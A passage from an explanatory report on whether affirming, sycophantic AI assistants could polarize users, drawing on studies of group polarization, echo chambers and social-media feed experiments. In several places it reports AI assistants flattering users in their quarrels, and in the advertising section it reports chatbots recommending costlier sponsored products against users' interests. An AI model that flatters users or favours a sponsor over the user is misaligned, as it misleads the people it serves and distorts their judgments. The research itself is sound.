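In an older experiment that comes closer to a quarrel, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996, *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*) gave 137 students short summaries of six legal disputes, including child custody cases. Some students read both sides' arguments. Others read the background and, for some cases, only one side's arguments. All the students guessed how many of 20 jurors, after reading all the material, had sided with the plaintiff.

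Students who had read only the plaintiff's arguments guessed 12.3 jurors on average, and those who had read only the defendant's guessed 9.5, even though both groups were repeatedly reminded that the jurors knew more than they did. The arguments were also predictable and added no facts to the background summary, so reading only one side should have made little difference. Students who had read one side were also slightly more confident than those who had read both. The bias was greatest when both sides had strong arguments, as they often do in the quarrels people find hardest to settle.

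*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people generally discount biased advice too little, even when they know about the adviser's conflict of interest. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe that disclosing the conflict would probably work if people were perfectly rational, because they could then discount the advice.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test with AI in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a real dispute of their own with an affirming AI, using much the same instructions as Cheng's earlier live chat. Some people saw no label. The others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. One said the chatbot was AI, another said it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third added to that warning that such agreement harmed relationships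 and well-being.

Saying only that the chatbot was AI had no measurable effect. The two warnings about agreement made people see the chatbot as less objective (by 0.11 SD) and trust it slightly less, but did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict. People seem to have believed the warning without applying it to their own case. The researchers suggest this may be because people readily accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them.

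Warnings could still help. Given the margins of error, they may have reduced people's sense of being in the right by as much as 0.2 SD, about a third of the difference between the affirming and critical AIs in Cheng's live chat. More importantly, everyone in the new experiment talked to an affirming AI. If affirmation mostly leaves people's view of a quarrel unchanged, as the comparisons with neutral AI suggest, the warnings had little influence to remove. Sceptical and trusting users would then give the same answers, and neither group would have learned anything about the other side.

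Brenner and colleagues greatly reduced the bias by asking students to judge how strong the other side's case was compared with the one they had read. This worked better than a warning. An assistant could do the same by asking Dana how good Lee's case would sound to a stranger before it comments on hers. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that assistants ask more questions and offer several perspectives instead of immediately validating the user. However, Dana might well answer that Lee has no case, since she has a stake in the dispute that the students didn't have in the lawsuits.

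## Whether a private chat can do what a like-minded group does

Most of the experiments so far involved one person and one chatbot, but psychologists first studied groups to learn how agreement makes people more extreme. When people who lean the same way discuss an issue, they usually end up leaning further that way, a tendency called group polarization. Despite the name, the group's members move together, so a society grows more divided only if different groups move in different directions.

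Suppose Dana belongs to a tenants' group whose members rate their support for a rent cap at 7 out of 10 on average. After they discuss it, the average might be 8. If an agreeing assistant could have the same effect on Dana and millions of others in private chats, opinions could polarize without any group discussion.

### What happens when like-minded people talk

James Stoner found the effect in his 1961 master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Management students read about people choosing between a safe option and a risky but more rewarding one, and decided what odds of success would justify the risk. They answered alone and then as a group. According to Sunstein (2000), in *Deliberative Trouble?*, 12 of the 13 groups moved towards more risk, as did their members' private opinions. Psychologists called this the "risky shift", but later found that some dilemmas, such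 as whether to marry, made groups more cautious. In both cases, groups moved further in the direction their members already favoured.

In 1969, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed that the same thing happens with political attitudes. French students who discussed President de Gaulle came to like him more, while those who discussed Americans came to like them less. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) reported in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* that more than 200 studies had found group polarization.

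The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied these findings to politics. He calls discussion groups of like-minded people "often a breeding ground for extreme movements" (Sunstein, 2009). But he also thinks they can be useful, because people in mixed groups tend to give little weight to the views of low-status members, who may need a group of their own to work out what they think.

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes a 2005 experiment in Colorado that tested the idea on ordinary citizens. In the experiment, 63 people met in small groups in liberal Boulder or conservative Colorado Springs. They discussed global warming, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions, and gave their opinions anonymously before and afterwards. Liberals became more liberal on all three issues and conservatives more conservative. The gap between the two cities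 grew, while disagreement within the groups shrank.

Every group in Colorado was like-minded, so that experiment can't show whether a mixed discussion would have had a different effect. A much larger experiment, reported in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), included both kinds of group. The researchers had 1,173 Americans discuss a policy by text in groups of three. The policies were ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), and police use of live facial recognition. The researchers wanted both a supporter and an opponent in every group, but on two of the policies they couldn't find enough people on one side, so 88 of the 391 groups were one-sided.

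Li's team measured extremity as the distance from the middle of a seven-point scale, from 0 to 3. During the discussion, extremity rose from 2.08 to 2.39 in the one-sided groups but barely changed in the two-sided groups, from 1.92 to 1.96. Groups were not randomly assigned to be one-sided, and most of the one-sided groups discussed broadcasting. But the difference remained when the researchers adjusted for topic, starting opinions and demographics.

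### A limitless supply of arguments

According to persuasive arguments theory, like-minded groups polarize because their members teach each other new reasons for what they already think. For example, five tenants might each come to a meeting knowing three arguments for a rent cap and one against it. If the arguments in favour are all different and the one against is the same, everyone could leave with 15 arguments for the cap and still only one against.

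Two kinds of experiment support this theory. In the early 1970s, Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur found that people became more extreme when they read new arguments without learning anyone else's opinion. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with 455 students, in which each group contained two opposed camps. Discussion should have driven the camps apart if people mainly wanted to match their own camp, but brought them together if people responded to arguments, since each camp would hear reasons it hadn't considered. The camps moved much closer, though less so on popular topics, where people had presumably heard most of the arguments before.

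A chatbot can easily supply the arguments this theory requires, and more of them than any tenants' group could. In the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, one-sided facts seemed to be what made people more extreme.

However, a chatbot can also give arguments for the other side. The ordinary chatbot that Conlon and Schwardmann tested gave about five arguments for the user's leaning for every three against it, but it still brought people with opposite leanings closer together. If a user had thought of four reasons for her choice and one against it, the chatbot's arguments would have been more balanced than her own, and probably more balanced than those she would have heard in a group that agreed with her. But in a personal quarrel, an assistant may be much more one-sided, as Cheng's affirming AI was.

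### Hearing one's own words back

People can also become more extreme by repeating their own views. Brauer and colleagues put 140 students into groups of four who broadly agreed on five political issues. The students met in pairs for a minute at a time, and a schedule determined which issue each of them talked about. Some students stated their view on an issue six times and others never did. Each time a student stated a view, it became about 0.09 points more extreme, on a scale where 14 was the maximum. Six statements would therefore add about half a point, compared with a total difference of about one point between issues the groups discussed and issues they didn't.

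Repetition had the strongest effect in student groups whose members repeated each other's arguments. A second experiment, in which some groups were told to use each other's arguments and others were told not to, confirmed this. Assistants often begin a reply by restating what the user has said, usually more clearly than the user did. If Dana complains about her landlord and an assistant restates her complaint in better prose, this may have much of the effect on her that the students had on each other.

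Li's experiment suggests that people can become more extreme even without a listener. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes writing about their views on the policy, while others watched an unrelated video. The writers ended up slightly more extreme (by 0.14 SD), even though they had been told to consider how an opponent might reason. This difference disappeared after the group discussion. A third set of participants spent the seven minutes with a chatbot that asked neutral questions about their reasoning. They did not become more extreme, and they reported more empathy for opponents than the writers did. The effect of a chatbot therefore seems to depend on how it responds to a user's opinion, and most assistants tend to give answers more than they ask questions.

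### Nobody to impress

The main alternative to persuasive arguments theory is social comparison. In this account, people want to think well of themselves and want others in the group to think well of them. A tenant who considers herself a strong supporter of the rent cap may discover at a meeting that her support is only average for the group, and move to a stronger position. According to Sunstein, learning other people's positions without discussing them produces a shift about half as large as discussion does.

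Psychologists argued for years about whether persuasive arguments or social comparison explains attitude polarization. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* maintains that arguments alone are enough to explain it, against critics who thought that comparison supplied the motive. David Myers and Helmut Lamm reviewed both accounts in 1976. In 1986, Daniel Isenberg concluded from 21 articles that both processes contribute, but that arguments usually have the larger effect.

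An assistant gives users little to compare themselves with. Dana gains no standing by sounding angrier about rents than ChatGPT does. An assistant may also count as only one voice, however often it agrees. In Brauer's first experiment, hearing a view from an additional person made students 0.21 points more extreme, a result just short of statistical significance. Hearing views more often had no reliable effect.

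Several chatbots at once might act more like a group than one does. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024), 94 people discussed two social issues with one, three or five AI agents. When the agents agreed with them, people's opinions on a six-point scale became more extreme by 0.25 points with one agent, 0.13 with three and 0.58 with five. Only the difference between three and five was significant, so the experiment doesn't show that a group of agents polarizes people more than a single agent does. One participant reported feeling pressure to agree with a single agent, compared with six of the 30 who faced five. Nearly everyone who felt left out did so because the agents disagreed with them.

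Sunstein mentions another possibility that would apply better to a chatbot. People may state their views cautiously for fear of seeming extreme, then drop that caution once someone agrees. A private chat carries almost no risk of embarrassment, so an assistant's agreement might encourage Dana to say, and then believe, what she would have been too timid to say at a meeting. Sunstein notes that nobody had tested this idea directly, even for groups.

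### No fellow members

A third explanation is group identity. John Turner and his colleagues argued in the 1980s that people adopt what they take to be their group's typical view, and that this view seems more extreme when a rival group is in sight. Sunstein reports that groups polarize more when their members feel they belong together, and more still when a rival appears. Renters who see themselves as a group would therefore shift further after meeting than renters who don't.

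An ordinary assistant doesn't belong to either side of a dispute, but a chatbot can apparently stand in for a group member if it is labeled as one. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, some people talked to a chatbot that presented itself as an opposing partisan and agreed with them on an issue. Compared with people whose chatbot was an agreeing ally, they saw the gap between the two parties on that issue shrink by about a fifth. Those who talked to a disagreeing chatbot from their own party still felt further from that party's position at least four weeks later. People seem to have drawn conclusions about the real parties from what the chatbots said.

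An assistant without a party label could have a weaker version of this effect by telling Dana that many tenants feel exactly as she does. She would then have a group, a shared view and, by implication, an opponent. No published experiment seems to have tested the effect of such statements.

### When a grievance becomes collective

People can become more extreme without becoming hostile to anyone, and they can be hostile without acting on it. Research on relative deprivation, the feeling of being unfairly worse off than others, helps explain when a grievance turns against a group. The idea comes from surveys of American soldiers in the Second World War. Samuel Stouffer's team found that military policemen were happier with their chances of promotion than airmen were, although airmen were promoted much more often. The airmen apparently compared themselves with their many promoted colleagues.

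In 1966 the British sociologist W. G. Runciman distinguished between people who feel that they personally are losing out and people who feel that their group is. This distinction matters for conflict. Heather Smith and colleagues reviewed 210 studies in 2012 and found that this feeling, known as relative deprivation, predicts behaviour better when both the feeling and the behaviour are personal or both concern the group. For example, a sense of group disadvantage predicts action on behalf of the group. The predictions are also better when researchers measure anger or resentment as well as the belief that one is worse off. In European surveys that Thomas Pettigrew and colleagues analysed in 2008, personal deprivation was linked to prejudice against immigrants mainly through people's feeling that their group was losing out.

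If an assistant tells Dana that her landlord overcharged her, she has a personal grievance that may end with a refund. The grievance becomes collective if the assistant instead tells her that landlords in her city have been exploiting tenants for years. That claim may be accurate, and an assistant that tends to put problems in context could easily make it. But most affirmation in interpersonal conflicts concerns personal grievances, and this research gives little reason to expect that kind of affirmation to make people hostile to groups.

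Protests, strikes and boycotts require more than a grievance. Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears combined 182 results in 2008 and found three predictors of collective action, each with a correlation of between 0.34 and 0.38:

- a sense of injustice, especially when it involves anger
- identification with the group, especially with a movement
- a belief that acting together will work

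Affirmation can directly strengthen a person's sense of injustice. An assistant can also make action look more promising, for instance by describing rent strikes that succeeded, though it could equally describe ones that ended in eviction. It contributes least to identification with a group, because nobody else is in the conversation.

Experiments suggest that other people's reactions also matter for the other two predictors. In studies that van Zomeren and colleagues published in 2004, students considered a plan that would disadvantage them. They became angrier on the group's behalf when they learned that fellow students also objected, and more confident that the group could succeed when they learned that fellow students were willing to act. Dana learns neither of these things about her neighbours from her private chat, even though they may be having the same conversation with the same assistant.

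This is the strongest reason to doubt that private affirmation will lead to mass conflict. Many people join a protest only once enough others have joined, so a city could have a hundred thousand angry tenants but no demonstration. But hidden anger can make a protest grow suddenly once something reveals how common it is. Sunstein suggests that communism in eastern Europe fell this way. If assistants affirmed the same grievance in millions of separate chats, one viral post might be enough to bring those people together.

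Visible support doesn't always increase turnout, though. Before a democracy march in Hong Kong in 2016, Davide Cantoni and colleagues told some students how many other students planned to attend. Those who had underestimated the number became less likely to go, perhaps because they thought their own attendance mattered less.

Some kinds of intergroup conflict require no coordination. A landlord can turn away applicants of a particular religion, and a voter can back a party that promises to punish a minority, without knowing that anyone else feels the same way. If affirming a collective grievance makes people more hostile, the effects could appear in such private decisions well before any protest. This is the best argument that private affirmation can do harm even without a group.

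### Taking the assistant's verdict to a meeting

Most users already belong to groups, such as families, workplaces, churches and group chats. Dana might ask her assistant about rents before a tenants' meeting, then arrive more certain and with several arguments her neighbours hadn't heard. Both could increase the group's shift, since new arguments move people and, as Sunstein notes, confident speakers are more persuasive. Groups that start further from the middle also tend to move further. A private effect too small to matter in one person might therefore grow when that person talks to people who agree with her.

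But if Dana's neighbours have all consulted similar assistants, they may arrive with the same arguments and have little to teach each other. The chats would then have brought forward a shift that the meeting would have caused anyway. Li's experiment shows a similar pattern, although its chatbot was neutral. Before the discussion, people who had talked to the chatbot changed their opinions more than the video watchers did (by 0.42 points, compared with 0.24). During the discussion, they changed them less (0.55, compared with 0.70). By the end, the chatbot users and the video watchers had changed by about the same amount.

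In a small experiment, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, had 83 students discuss with a chatbot whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. For each student, the chatbot always agreed, always disagreed, or gave both sides. The students then discussed the question with a person who disagreed with them. Those who had talked to the agreeing chatbot expressed agreement with that person in 49% of exchanges, compared with 39% after the balanced chatbot and 31% after the opposing one. All three groups expressed disagreement about equally often.

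The students seem to have picked up the chatbot's manners, which is some evidence that affirmation doesn't make people harder to talk to. But the human was a research assistant who followed a script and worked towards a consensus, and the topic gave nobody a reason to feel wronged. The experiment also didn't test how the students behave among allies, where a more agreeable manner could make a group polarize faster.

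Assistants might also keep people away from groups. If Monday's chat leaves Dana feeling that she has talked enough, as affirming chats did for some of Ibrahim's participants, she may skip Tuesday's meeting. Fewer such meetings would mean less group polarization, but also fewer chances for tenants to discover that the same landlord has overcharged all of them.

To test this directly, researchers could recruit existing groups, such as tenants' associations or local party branches, and randomly assign whole groups to consult an affirming assistant, a neutral one or none before they meet. They would measure members' opinions and hostility towards the other side before the chat, after it and after the meeting, and count how many members attended.

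## What studies of echo chambers and social media feeds showed

Long before people could ask AI assistants about their personal conflicts, many feared that personalized media would divide society by showing everyone what they already agreed with. Researchers have spent about two decades testing that fear on websites and social media, and their results help show how far to trust similar fears about AI affirmation. Echo chambers turned out to be rarer than many expected. Changing people's feeds had small effects or none, and the effects weren't always the ones the theory predicted.

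### How many people live in an echo chamber

An echo chamber is a setting in which a person meets mostly views that agree with their own. Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, credit Cass Sunstein with introducing the term. Eli Pariser, an activist and entrepreneur, coined "filter bubble" in a 2011 book about recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders what a user sees. He worried that these systems would create "a unique universe of information for each of us". Dana would be in an echo chamber if she chose to read only tenants' newsletters, and in a filter bubble if a recommender system hid the landlords' side from her without her choosing it.

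Surveys and browsing records later showed that few people get their news this way. A 2022 review, the Reuters Institute's *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, describes a seven-country survey of how many people got news only from outlets with audiences on one side of politics. In Britain, about 2% of people used only left-leaning outlets and 5% only right-leaning ones. The United States was the only country where the two groups together exceeded 10%. In every country, many more people than this did not regularly read any online news. The review also found that search engines and social media generally lead people to slightly more varied news, the opposite of what Pariser feared.

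Television seems to isolate more people in partisan news than the internet does. Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences*, tracked what tens of thousands of Americans watched on television and read on their computers between 2016 and 2019. They counted people as segregated in a given month if they spent at least half of their news time on sources from one political side. By that standard, about 4% of Americans were segregated online and 17% through television. Online segregation rarely lasted. Of the people with a left-leaning online diet in one month, 21% still had one the next month and 2% after six months. For right-leaning diets, the figures were 29% and 6%. The browsing data did not cover phones, where people may read differently.

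Many other studies report echo chambers. Hartmann's team reviewed 129 studies and found that the results depend largely on the method. Studies that map who interacts with whom on a social network often find echo chambers, while surveys and studies of people's wider media use tend not to. Both findings can be right, because someone might follow only tenants' activists on X and still hear a landlord interviewed on the evening news.

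### Taking like-minded posts away

One-sided feeds could still polarize the people who see them. Academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to test this on users during the 2020 US election. They published the first results in 2023.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, began by measuring what American users saw. The median user got 50% of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 15% from sources with opposing politics. Only about a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Political posts made up only about 7% of what the median user saw.

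The researchers then ran a three-month experiment with 23,377 volunteers, reducing the like-minded content that some of them saw. Such content made up 36% of what this group saw, compared with 54% in the control group. The reduction had no detectable effect on any of the eight main measures of attitudes, which included affective polarization and how extreme people's views were. Seven of the eight estimated effects were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero.

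Two related experiments also found no change in polarization. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the usual ranking on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological feed for three months. People spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes stayed much the same. In the other experiment, summarized by Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023), researchers randomly chose some of about 23,000 Facebook users and removed all reshared posts from their feeds for three months. Those users saw much less political news, but the researchers detected no effect on their opinions.

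The chronological feed was a poor test of the filter bubble, though. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, a researcher's commentary on the Meta papers, points out that Facebook's ranking had shown people less political content from like-minded sources than the chronological feed did. If so, switching off the ranking did not take people out of a filter bubble.

### Hostile posts and colder feelings

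Later experiments varied what the posts in people's feeds said, not just who wrote them. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) studied 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to an AI model, which identified political posts expressing at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. These posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

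The study lasted ten days, with the first three as a baseline. For the remaining week, the extension moved hostile posts lower in some participants' feeds. For others, it added hostile posts that matched their politics. Each group had a control group whose feeds stayed the same.

In the preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on the feeling thermometer, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Both margins of error are wide, running from almost zero to more than 4 degrees. Extra hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they were scrolling, by 4 to 5 points out of 100, but these effects had disappeared by the final survey. The researchers did not test whether the change in warmth lasted.

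Piccardi's experiment probably found an effect where Nyhan's did not because it targeted hostility. Nyhan's experiment reduced like-minded content on Facebook, which lowered the share of uncivil posts only from 3.2% to 2.8%, whereas Piccardi's extension cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%. Adding hostile posts may also matter more than removing them. The group that saw more hostile posts became colder, and its feelings changed about as much as those of the group that saw 91% fewer, even though it saw only 23% more than its control group.

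A longer experiment found a similar but smaller effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) changed the feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X users from September 2024 to February 2025. It assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, such as one that promoted compassionate posts and demoted insults, and one that added news from a balanced set of outlets. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees. Their effect on the study's broader index of affective polarization was only 0.027 standard deviations, and the researchers found no change in support for political violence.

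Stray's team says that affective polarization in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades, so a drop of 1.5 degrees equals two and a half years of increase. The drop sounds large in those terms mainly because the annual rise is small. A person whose ratings of the two parties were 50 degrees apart would now rate them 48.5 degrees apart.

### Why switching an algorithm on and off gives different answers

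The Meta experiments tested what happens when people lose something they are used to. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching a feed algorithm on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, X let people choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one, which also included posts from accounts they didn't follow. The researchers paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed. About a quarter of them had previously used the chronological feed, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some of that group and off for some of the rest.

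The table shows the effect of each switch in standard deviations, compared with people who stayed on their original feed. Positive numbers mean more of the outcome.

| Outcome | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
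| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on made people's opinions slightly more conservative, but switching it off did not make them more liberal. None of the effects in the last column is statistically significant. Sample size can't easily explain the difference, because about three times as many people took part in the comparison that showed no significant effect.

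Gauthier's team suggests that the algorithm changed whom people followed. Suppose the algorithm shows Dana posts by an angry housing activist, and she follows him. If X later switches her to the chronological feed, she will still see his posts, because that feed shows the accounts she follows. An experiment that starts at this point will find little difference between people on the two feeds, because both groups read the activist.

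The data support this explanation. People who had switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end, posts from conservative accounts would have been 60% more common in their chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched, though few participants provided this information. It is also possible that people who had chosen the chronological feed were easier to influence. The researchers adjusted for differences such as age and education, but could not adjust for personality.

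If the first explanation is right, the Meta experiments may have missed effects that had already happened. Gauthier and colleagues note that leaving Facebook altogether reduced political polarization in a 2018 experiment. Unlike a change to the feed's ranking, leaving a platform also cuts people off from the accounts they followed there.

However, the experiment on X doesn't support the filter bubble theory. The algorithm showed a larger share of conservative political content to Democrats and everyone else, and opinions moved in one direction instead of spreading apart. The change seems to have happened mainly among Republicans and independents. Affective polarization did not change, perhaps because X's algorithm did not alter the amount of hostile content as sharply as Piccardi's extension did.

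Like the Meta studies, experiments on AI may miss effects that developed before the experiment began. Many people assigned to a neutral AI have probably already had months of affirming replies from an ordinary one. If those replies have made them slower to phone a frank friend, three weeks with a neutral AI may not restore the habit. Researchers would then see little difference between affirming and neutral AI, even though affirmation had changed people's behaviour. For the same reason, making assistants franker might not undo any effects they have already had.

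### What a short experiment can miss

Some effects may take years to appear, and Nyhan and colleagues say their experiment cannot capture the cumulative effects of years of Facebook use. They found no differences between people who had joined recently and people who had joined long ago, but by then almost everyone in the United States had been living with social media for a decade.

Experiments that assign individuals to different feeds also miss anything that affects everyone. For example, if a politician notices that insults spread well on X and starts insulting her opponents on television too, voters will hear the insults whatever feed they have. The experimental and control groups may become equally more hostile, in which case the experiment would find no difference between them. Stray and colleagues expect their alternative feeds would have a larger effect if a platform gave them to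 everyone, partly because politicians and journalists would then have a reason to post differently. That is plausible but untested, and the effect these experiments miss could be small.

Brief experiments can also exaggerate effects. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, short chats with an agreeing opponent had more than three times the effect of Stray's feeds on the gap in warmth between the parties, but that effect soon faded. Stray's team measured a smaller effect in people whose feeds had been altered for months. Such long-term measurements are more useful for judging how AI affects a society, but hardly any exist for AI assistants.

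### How an assistant differs from a feed

Hostile content is the feature of feeds that most clearly worsens feelings about opponents, and assistants show much less of it. Dana may see landlords mocking tenants and tenants calling landlords parasites when she scrolls through X, but she sees neither when she asks an assistant about her rent. Piccardi's results are therefore no reason to expect ordinary affirmation to make people colder towards the other party.

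These findings are more worrying if an assistant joins in a user's contempt for political opponents. The posts that Piccardi's extension added came from the participant's own side, so they resembled what Dana would read if her assistant agreed that the opposing party's voters were enemies of democracy. An assistant that only said she had reason to be upset about her rent would be much milder. How often assistants express contempt for a user's opponents matters a great deal, and the general rate of affirmation doesn't measure it.

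Feeds also reward people for being angry in public. *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, a June 2026 newspaper commentary by Brady and Finkel of Northwestern University, explains that users who get likes for expressing outrage learn to express more of it. It adds that feeds over-represent extreme voices, which makes people think their fellow citizens are more hostile than they are. A private chat has no audience to reward Dana's anger, and it doesn't give anyone else a false picture of what tenants think. Much of the harm people attribute to feeds depends on posts being public, so it should not carry over to assistants unless users post their chats.

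But privacy also protects a user from being contradicted. If Dana told her story on Facebook, Lee's cousin might reply that she had left out the password. The same may be true of opinions in general. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* reports on a survey of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization. Social platforms were nearly three times as likely as conversations with AI to make people doubt their beliefs. The answers are self-reported, and doubt is not always an improvement, since false claims can cause it too. Still, the result suggests that feeds expose people to more disagreement than assistants do.

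A feed can only choose among posts that people have already written, none of which is about Dana's wifi password, but an assistant writes a new reply to fit her account. In this sense, an assistant comes closer to Pariser's "unique universe of information" than any feed has. It may also be harder to escape in a personal dispute than in politics. Few people live in political echo chambers because most also come across a broadcaster, a newspaper or a colleague with other views. News outlets don't report on disputes like Dana's, so if she doesn't talk to Lee or a mutual friend, the assistant may be her only source.

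The reassuring evidence about echo chambers should therefore apply much better to political opinions than to personal quarrels. Someone who discusses rent caps with an agreeable assistant still sees the news, and the assistant is likely to be a small part of what they hear about politics. Nyhan's results suggest that reducing agreement in one such source changes little, but they provide almost no evidence about a dispute that only two people know about.

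As with the feed on X, the effects of an assistant's affirmation should persist after the affirmation is removed, though for different reasons. Users don't follow accounts in a chat, but an assistant with memory may keep Dana's description of Lee as a selfish flatmate and use it months later. Even if the assistant has no memory, Dana may repeat its arguments to her friends.

X's algorithm moved people in one direction, and a widely used assistant could too. Affirmation alone pushes people further the way they already lean, so Dana and Lee would each become surer of their own side. But if an assistant also tended to advise everyone to set firmer boundaries, both might become less willing to compromise. Studies that only measure whether users move apart would miss this shared shift.

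### Will advertising push assistants the same way?

Brady and Finkel were responding to claims, such as those in the Financial Times analysis, that AI will be an antidote to social media. They think the differences between feeds and assistants matter less than how companies make money. Facebook began ranking posts by popularity in 2009, and other platforms followed, because advertising revenue depended on how long people stayed. According to Brady and Finkel, the companies' systems promoted outrage because it held users' attention, not because anyone set out to polarize them. They argue that flattery could play the same role in chatbots. A company that depends on advertising would gradually favour whatever kept people talking, including agreement with their political grievances.

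The business model has already started to change. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, and within six weeks they were earning revenue at a rate of more than $100 million a year, according to Brady and Finkel. By October, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa were studying who sees the ads on ChatGPT's free and low-cost versions (*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, 2026). According to Space Daily, OpenAI promised that ads would never influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would "not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". Brady and Finkel reply that Facebook gave similar assurances about its feed. They think the danger is that the need for attention will shape many small design decisions, rather than that an advertiser will change an answer.

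There is some evidence that AI models can put a company's interests ahead of the user's. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested models in situations where the two conflicted, and most models favoured the company in many of them. In 83% of cases, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative. But these tests were about selling things, and a model that steers a user towards an expensive router might still tell her frankly that she owes someone an apology.

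The feed experiments found only a loose link between polarization and engagement, which partly answers the argument about business models. Piccardi's participants did not use X significantly more or less when the extension changed how many hostile posts they saw. In Stray's experiment, the alternative feeds reduced daily time on Facebook and Reddit by less than half a minute each and increased daily time on X by about a third of a minute. If companies can make feeds less divisive with so little effect on how much people use them, commercial pressure doesn't force them to divide people, but it also gives them little reason to change their feeds.

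The link between flattery and engagement also looks weak. Users' liking for affirmation seems to level off at about the amount assistants already provide. Some of Ibrahim's participants felt they had talked enough after an affirming chat, which might shorten their conversations. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 77% of people wished AI offered more corrections and other viewpoints. But such wishes don't reliably show what people will keep using, since participants in Naveed and Fain's study were less satisfied with a version that put accuracy first.

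Advertising may also reward different behavior in an assistant than in a feed. A feed shows ads between posts, so the company earns more the longer people scroll. An assistant can show an ad when someone asks which router to buy, and the company may earn more from that question than from an hour of complaints about a flatmate. But a person who confides in an assistant may come to trust it and ask it about routers later. Companies can measure which effect is larger by comparing versions of an assistant over several months, while outside researchers have mostly had to rely on experiments that lasted a few minutes or weeks.

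## How small effects on individuals could add up across a society

Dana's assistant may make her slightly less willing to apologize to Lee, which matters to few people besides them. The third premise of the claim is that millions of such changes persist and add up. Nobody has measured the total for a whole society, but a short formula shows what it depends on.

### An accounting formula

For an outcome such as willingness to apologize, the average change across a society is roughly:

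share exposed × effect per person × persistence + spillovers − what the replaced source would have done

The share exposed is the proportion of people who get affirming replies about a grievance. The effect per person is how much those replies initially change each person, compared with getting no advice. Persistence is the fraction of that change that remains when it could affect the conflict, such as when Dana next meets Lee in the kitchen. Spillovers are changes in people who did not consult the AI. The last term is the effect those same people's usual source of advice would have had, scaled the same way.

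Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of people take a quarrel to an affirming assistant, that this makes them 0.2 SD less willing to apologize, and that half the effect remains when they next see the other person. Without spillovers, average willingness falls by 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.01 SD. If they would otherwise have phoned friends who had three quarters of the same effect, the assistant accounts for a drop of only 0.0025 SD. If frank friends would have made them 0.2 SD more willing to apologize, it accounts for a drop of 0.02 SD, eight times as much. An experiment that compares an affirming AI directly with the source it replaces already measures this difference, so subtracting the source's effect from the result would count it twice.

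Polls give a fair idea of how many people bring AI their difficulties with other people. In the Elon University poll, 7 to 14% of American adults online had done so. But polls don't show what the AI replied, and much of the research on replies may not describe what ordinary users see. Researchers usually send questions through an API, a connection for software developers, while most people use an app or website, where the company may add its own instructions. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, sent ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek the same 1,000 Reddit posts, all by people the forum had blamed, through both the API and the website. The websites generally gave more sycophantic replies, so studies that rely on APIs may underestimate users' exposure to sycophancy.

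The harm also depends on who is exposed. If the people whose quarrels AI affirmation would worsen most were also the most likely to seek it, an experiment on average users would underestimate the harm. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for a similar pattern in 30 decision tasks, none of which was a quarrel, and found no sign that people wanted AI help more on tasks where it did less to bring opposite-leaning participants together.

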